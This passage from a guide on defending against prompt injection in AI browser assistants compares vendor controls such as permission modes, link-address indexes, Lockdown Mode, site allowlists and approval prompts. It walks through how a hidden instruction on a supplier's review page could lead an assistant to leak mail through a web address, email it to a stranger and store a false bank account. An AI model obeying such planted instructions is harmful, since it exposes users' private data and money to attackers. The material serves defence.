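Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from adult sites and known piracy sites. It also blocked banking sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote their paper, but Claude now asks for permission before opening a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. This lets users get help with a bank statement, but the protection now depends on how they respond to the request.

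Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the first, Claude asks before each action. In the second, it checks each action for danger and pauses only when it finds a reason to. In the third, it acts without asking or running the automatic checks. The first mode was the default when Manifold Security tested Claude, but the newer side panel starts in the second.

Some limits apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to delete something permanently or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It may not make purchases or create accounts, so the employee cannot have it place an order with the supplier. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions also includes following instructions in emails and web pages, but when a prompt injection succeeds, the model has broken that rule.

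In Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards, attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time. The tests combined techniques already known to work, so a new technique might succeed more often.

Anthropic does not claim these safeguards are sufficient. It strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data, and suggests avoiding unfamiliar sites and sites where strangers can post. If the employee followed this advice strictly, she would not use Claude in her company mailbox or on a supplier's page with customer reviews.

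### Browsing without the user's accounts

Atlas had a logged-out mode that put most private data out of an attacker's reach. In this mode, the agent did not use existing cookies and could not enter the user's accounts without her specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The mode is no longer available because OpenAI has retired Atlas, as OpenAI's *Web browsing settings on ChatGPT Atlas* confirms.

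The ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser keeps its own cookies, so it offers something similar as long as the user does not sign in to anything there. By default, it asks before using each new website. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends this browser for public pages and the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing accounts. The employee could have the supplier's page summarised in the built-in browser while staying signed in to her mail in Chrome.

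OpenAI, by contrast, has loosened the limits on ChatGPT's cloud browser. In July the browser accepted no passwords and stopped when a site required one, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It can now stay signed in between tasks, which makes it useful for many more jobs, but users can no longer assume that it has no access to their accounts.

### OpenAI's rule for links

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI similarly tries to limit what a deceived assistant can send out. It had reason to expect deception, because an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of tests.

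OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one limit on which links ChatGPT can open automatically. The exact address must be in an index built by OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects public web pages and has no access to anyone's conversations. If a model has just written part of the employee's quotation into an address, that address will almost certainly not be in the index. ChatGPT then looks for another source or warns her before opening the link.

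Checking the exact address avoids a weakness of approving whole domains. Trusted sites may forward requests elsewhere, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and a domain can change hands, as Salesforce's expired one did in ForcedLeak. In all three cases the address carried fresh private data, so the crawler presumably had never visited it.

The rule adds a step to opening some ordinary links, because ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. The rule also protects only against data hidden in a web address. Preventing leaks through emails or forms on approved pages requires a different control, and a public page can still contain a false statement or a hostile instruction.

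### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode blocks more of the ways data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intended it for people such as executives and security staff, and said most users did not need it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, thought it looked "really good" and related it to his three conditions for data theft.

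In this mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of contacting live sites. The mode also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, and ChatGPT may not show images in its answers. An attacker whose prompt injection succeeds then has far fewer ways to extract data. But the employee loses much of what makes an assistant useful for research, and the saved copy of the supplier's page might show last month's price.

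The saved copy can also contain the hostile text. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that an injection may still make an answer wrong, and that the mode does not change memory, file uploads or network access in Codex. A user with a personal account can switch it off for a single chat.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode stops connected apps from accessing outside services live or making changes in them when this would conflict with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, it does not automatically turn off every app, so if an administrator lets a mail connector send messages, an attacker could still use it to send data out. OpenAI advises companies not to allow apps they do not trust, or any action whose results an attacker might see. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky, but this can still supply the private data that an attack leaks.

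### What employers can restrict

A company can start by deciding which employees may use an AI browser and on which sites. Anthropic recommends a pilot with a small group and a short list of approved sites. In its help pages, Anthropic tells administrators that its browser extension is off by default for Enterprise customers, but elsewhere it says the extension turns on unless the company has already disabled it. Administrators should therefore check the setting.

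OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes more detailed controls. An administrator can block all sites by default and allow chosen origins, with separate settings for uploads and downloads. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, and an employee's approval cannot override it. Chrome has similar policies for its own agent, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*.

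Like Rahman and Kim's list of permitted destinations, a list of approved sites works regardless of the model's output. But it doesn't restrict who wrote the content on those sites, so approving the company's mail service also lets in messages from strangers.

Separate browser profiles reduce what an assistant can reach. Each profile has its own cookies, so an assistant in a profile without banking, payroll or mail accounts has no session to misuse on those sites. Employees then have to switch profiles when a task needs one of those accounts. Importing cookies and passwords would undo the separation, and OpenAI lets administrators stop employees from importing them into its built-in browser.

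The same reasoning applies to connectors. An assistant that answers questions about old orders needs to read mail, perhaps from only one shared mailbox, but not send it. Companies also have to consider employees' personal assistants, which CoSnitch showed could expose work mail. Anthropic offers a Chrome policy that limits which organisation's accounts people can use with its extension, but the policy has no effect on home computers that the employer doesn't manage.

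Berschadski says that Chrome's paid business version can apply a company's data-loss rules to agents as well as people. Such rules could stop an agent from pasting customer records into an unapproved site. Berschadski gives no test results, and the filter in Rahman and Kim's experiment missed a disguised secret, which is a reason not to rely on content checks alone. The National Cyber Security Centre's warning against using a language model still applies where even an occasional leak would be unacceptable.

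### Logs and incident response

After a suspected attack, investigators have to separate the employee's actions from her assistant's. The mail service's records may not show the difference, because both used the same account. According to Berschadski, Chrome's browsing history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background as agent actions. This would show that the agent had visited the mailbox, but not necessarily which messages it read.

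OpenAI does not keep a separate, complete record of what its Codex extension does in Chrome. It stores browser activity only when it becomes part of the conversation, for example as page text, screenshots or tool requests. The conversation may therefore be the best evidence of an attack, and an employee who deletes it out of embarrassment could make it much harder to reconstruct what happened.

The attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT suggest a sensible order for the response:

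1. Stop the task in the assistant's own controls. Closing the tab did not stop Reprompt or CoSnitch.
2. Disconnect its connectors and end its sessions. For ChatGPT's cloud browser, this means clearing the site's data in ChatGPT's settings, as Notebookcheck explains.
3. Save the conversation and any logs.
4. Replace passwords and access keys that the assistant could have read, including any that colleagues had sent by email.
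5. Check the assistant's memory, its saved approvals and the browsing history for anything the attacker may have planted, which a new password would not remove.

### What users can and cannot notice

Looking carefully at a page is poor protection against prompt injection. All seven assistants that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested read text outside the visible part of the page. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read completely hidden elements. The employee could scroll through every review on the supplier's page and still miss an instruction that her assistant would read.

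Anthropic advises users to stop a task if Claude changes the subject, opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information. These signs are useful, but by the time they appear the model may already be following the attacker's instructions, and an altered summary may give no sign.

Users have more influence over what the assistant can reach. They can sign out of sensitive accounts before letting it use the browser, lock their password manager, and disconnect services they no longer use. Signing out is inconvenient, and it doesn't protect accounts that the assistant can also reach through a connector. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that can differ between two accounts in the same app. The employee could require approval for her work mailbox and allow more freedom in a personal one.

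Users who read a pre-filled prompt before pressing Enter would spot many of the marketing buttons Microsoft found, because the instruction to remember a company is visible. This would not have helped against Reprompt or CoSnitch, whose links ran the prompt immediately. Users can also catch an unwanted preference by reviewing saved memories every few weeks, but they may need to check a plausible account number against an old invoice.

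### When human approval helps

Approval requests are the weakest of these controls if they come too often, because few people would keep reading them carefully. If the employee's assistant opens 100 web pages a day and asks her permission for each, then at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, about one request in 125,000 would involve a page with an injection. She would see one about every five working years.

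OpenAI likewise warns that false alarms about links can train people to click through without thinking. It gives no measurements, but careless approval let more attacks succeed in Motwani's simulation.

One answer is to ask users for approval less often. In Claude's automatic mode, software reviews routine actions, which replaces the risk of a tired user missing an attack with the risk of the software missing it. Users can also reduce the number of requests by choosing to always allow a site, but this removes the approval check from every later visit. OpenAI lets employers forbid these permanent approvals and limit ordinary ones to a single request or conversation.

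Vendors can also make each approval request more informative. When ChatGPT detects that it is about to send something from the conversation to an outside party, it may show the user the exact information and ask her to confirm. OpenAI says such cases are rare. The employee learns almost nothing about an attack from a box that reads "Allow this website?" If the box instead shows last year's quotation and an unfamiliar address, she can see that something is wrong without finding the hidden text.

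Asking the user for approval should work best when she did not expect to send anything. If she has asked the assistant to email the supplier, a request to approve an email looks normal, and she has to notice that one letter of the address is different. OpenAI does not report how often people catch such a change. The attacker must also be unable to interfere with the approval request, which is not the case in Claude's Dispatch.

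### The supplier's page

Suppose one review on the supplier's page contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find last year's quotation in the employee's mail, send it to a stranger and remember a false bank account for the supplier. The employee asks only for a summary. The table shows where existing controls could interrupt the attack.

| What the assistant does | Control that could stop it | When the control fails |
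|---|---|---|
| Reads the review | A list of approved sites that leaves out the supplier | The company needs the page and approves it |
| Follows the instruction | Training and detectors | The wording gets past both |
| Opens her mailbox | No mail connector, and a browser profile without her accounts; Chrome's limits on sites | The task requires her mail |
| Sends the quotation in a web address | OpenAI's and Google's rules for unknown addresses; Lockdown Mode | The data leaves by another route |
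| Sends it by email or through a form | A connector that can only read; a confirmation that shows the text and recipient | She approves it without reading |
| Saves the false account | Turning memory off, or reviewing it later | The entry looks genuine |
| Gives her a false summary | Checking important facts elsewhere | She relies on the summary |

For a simple summary, the third row offers the most dependable protection. The assistant does not need her mail for this task, so removing its access loses nothing. Without that access, the model cannot steal the quotation even if it follows the hostile instruction completely.

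The comparison with last year's price is harder, because it requires both the page and the mailbox. She could split the work between two assistants. One, in a browser with no signed-in accounts, could extract the new prices. She would check them against the page and type them into a separate chat with an assistant that can read her mail but not send any. That assistant could draft the reply for her to send herself. The hidden text would stay out of the context containing her mail, as long as she copied only the numbers and the two chats did not share a memory.

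This takes her a few extra minutes. The mailbox may also contain a hostile message from a stranger, so the second assistant still needs limits on links and outgoing messages. Before paying the supplier, she should confirm any new bank account by phone, using a number from an old contract rather than from the page, the email or her assistant's memory.
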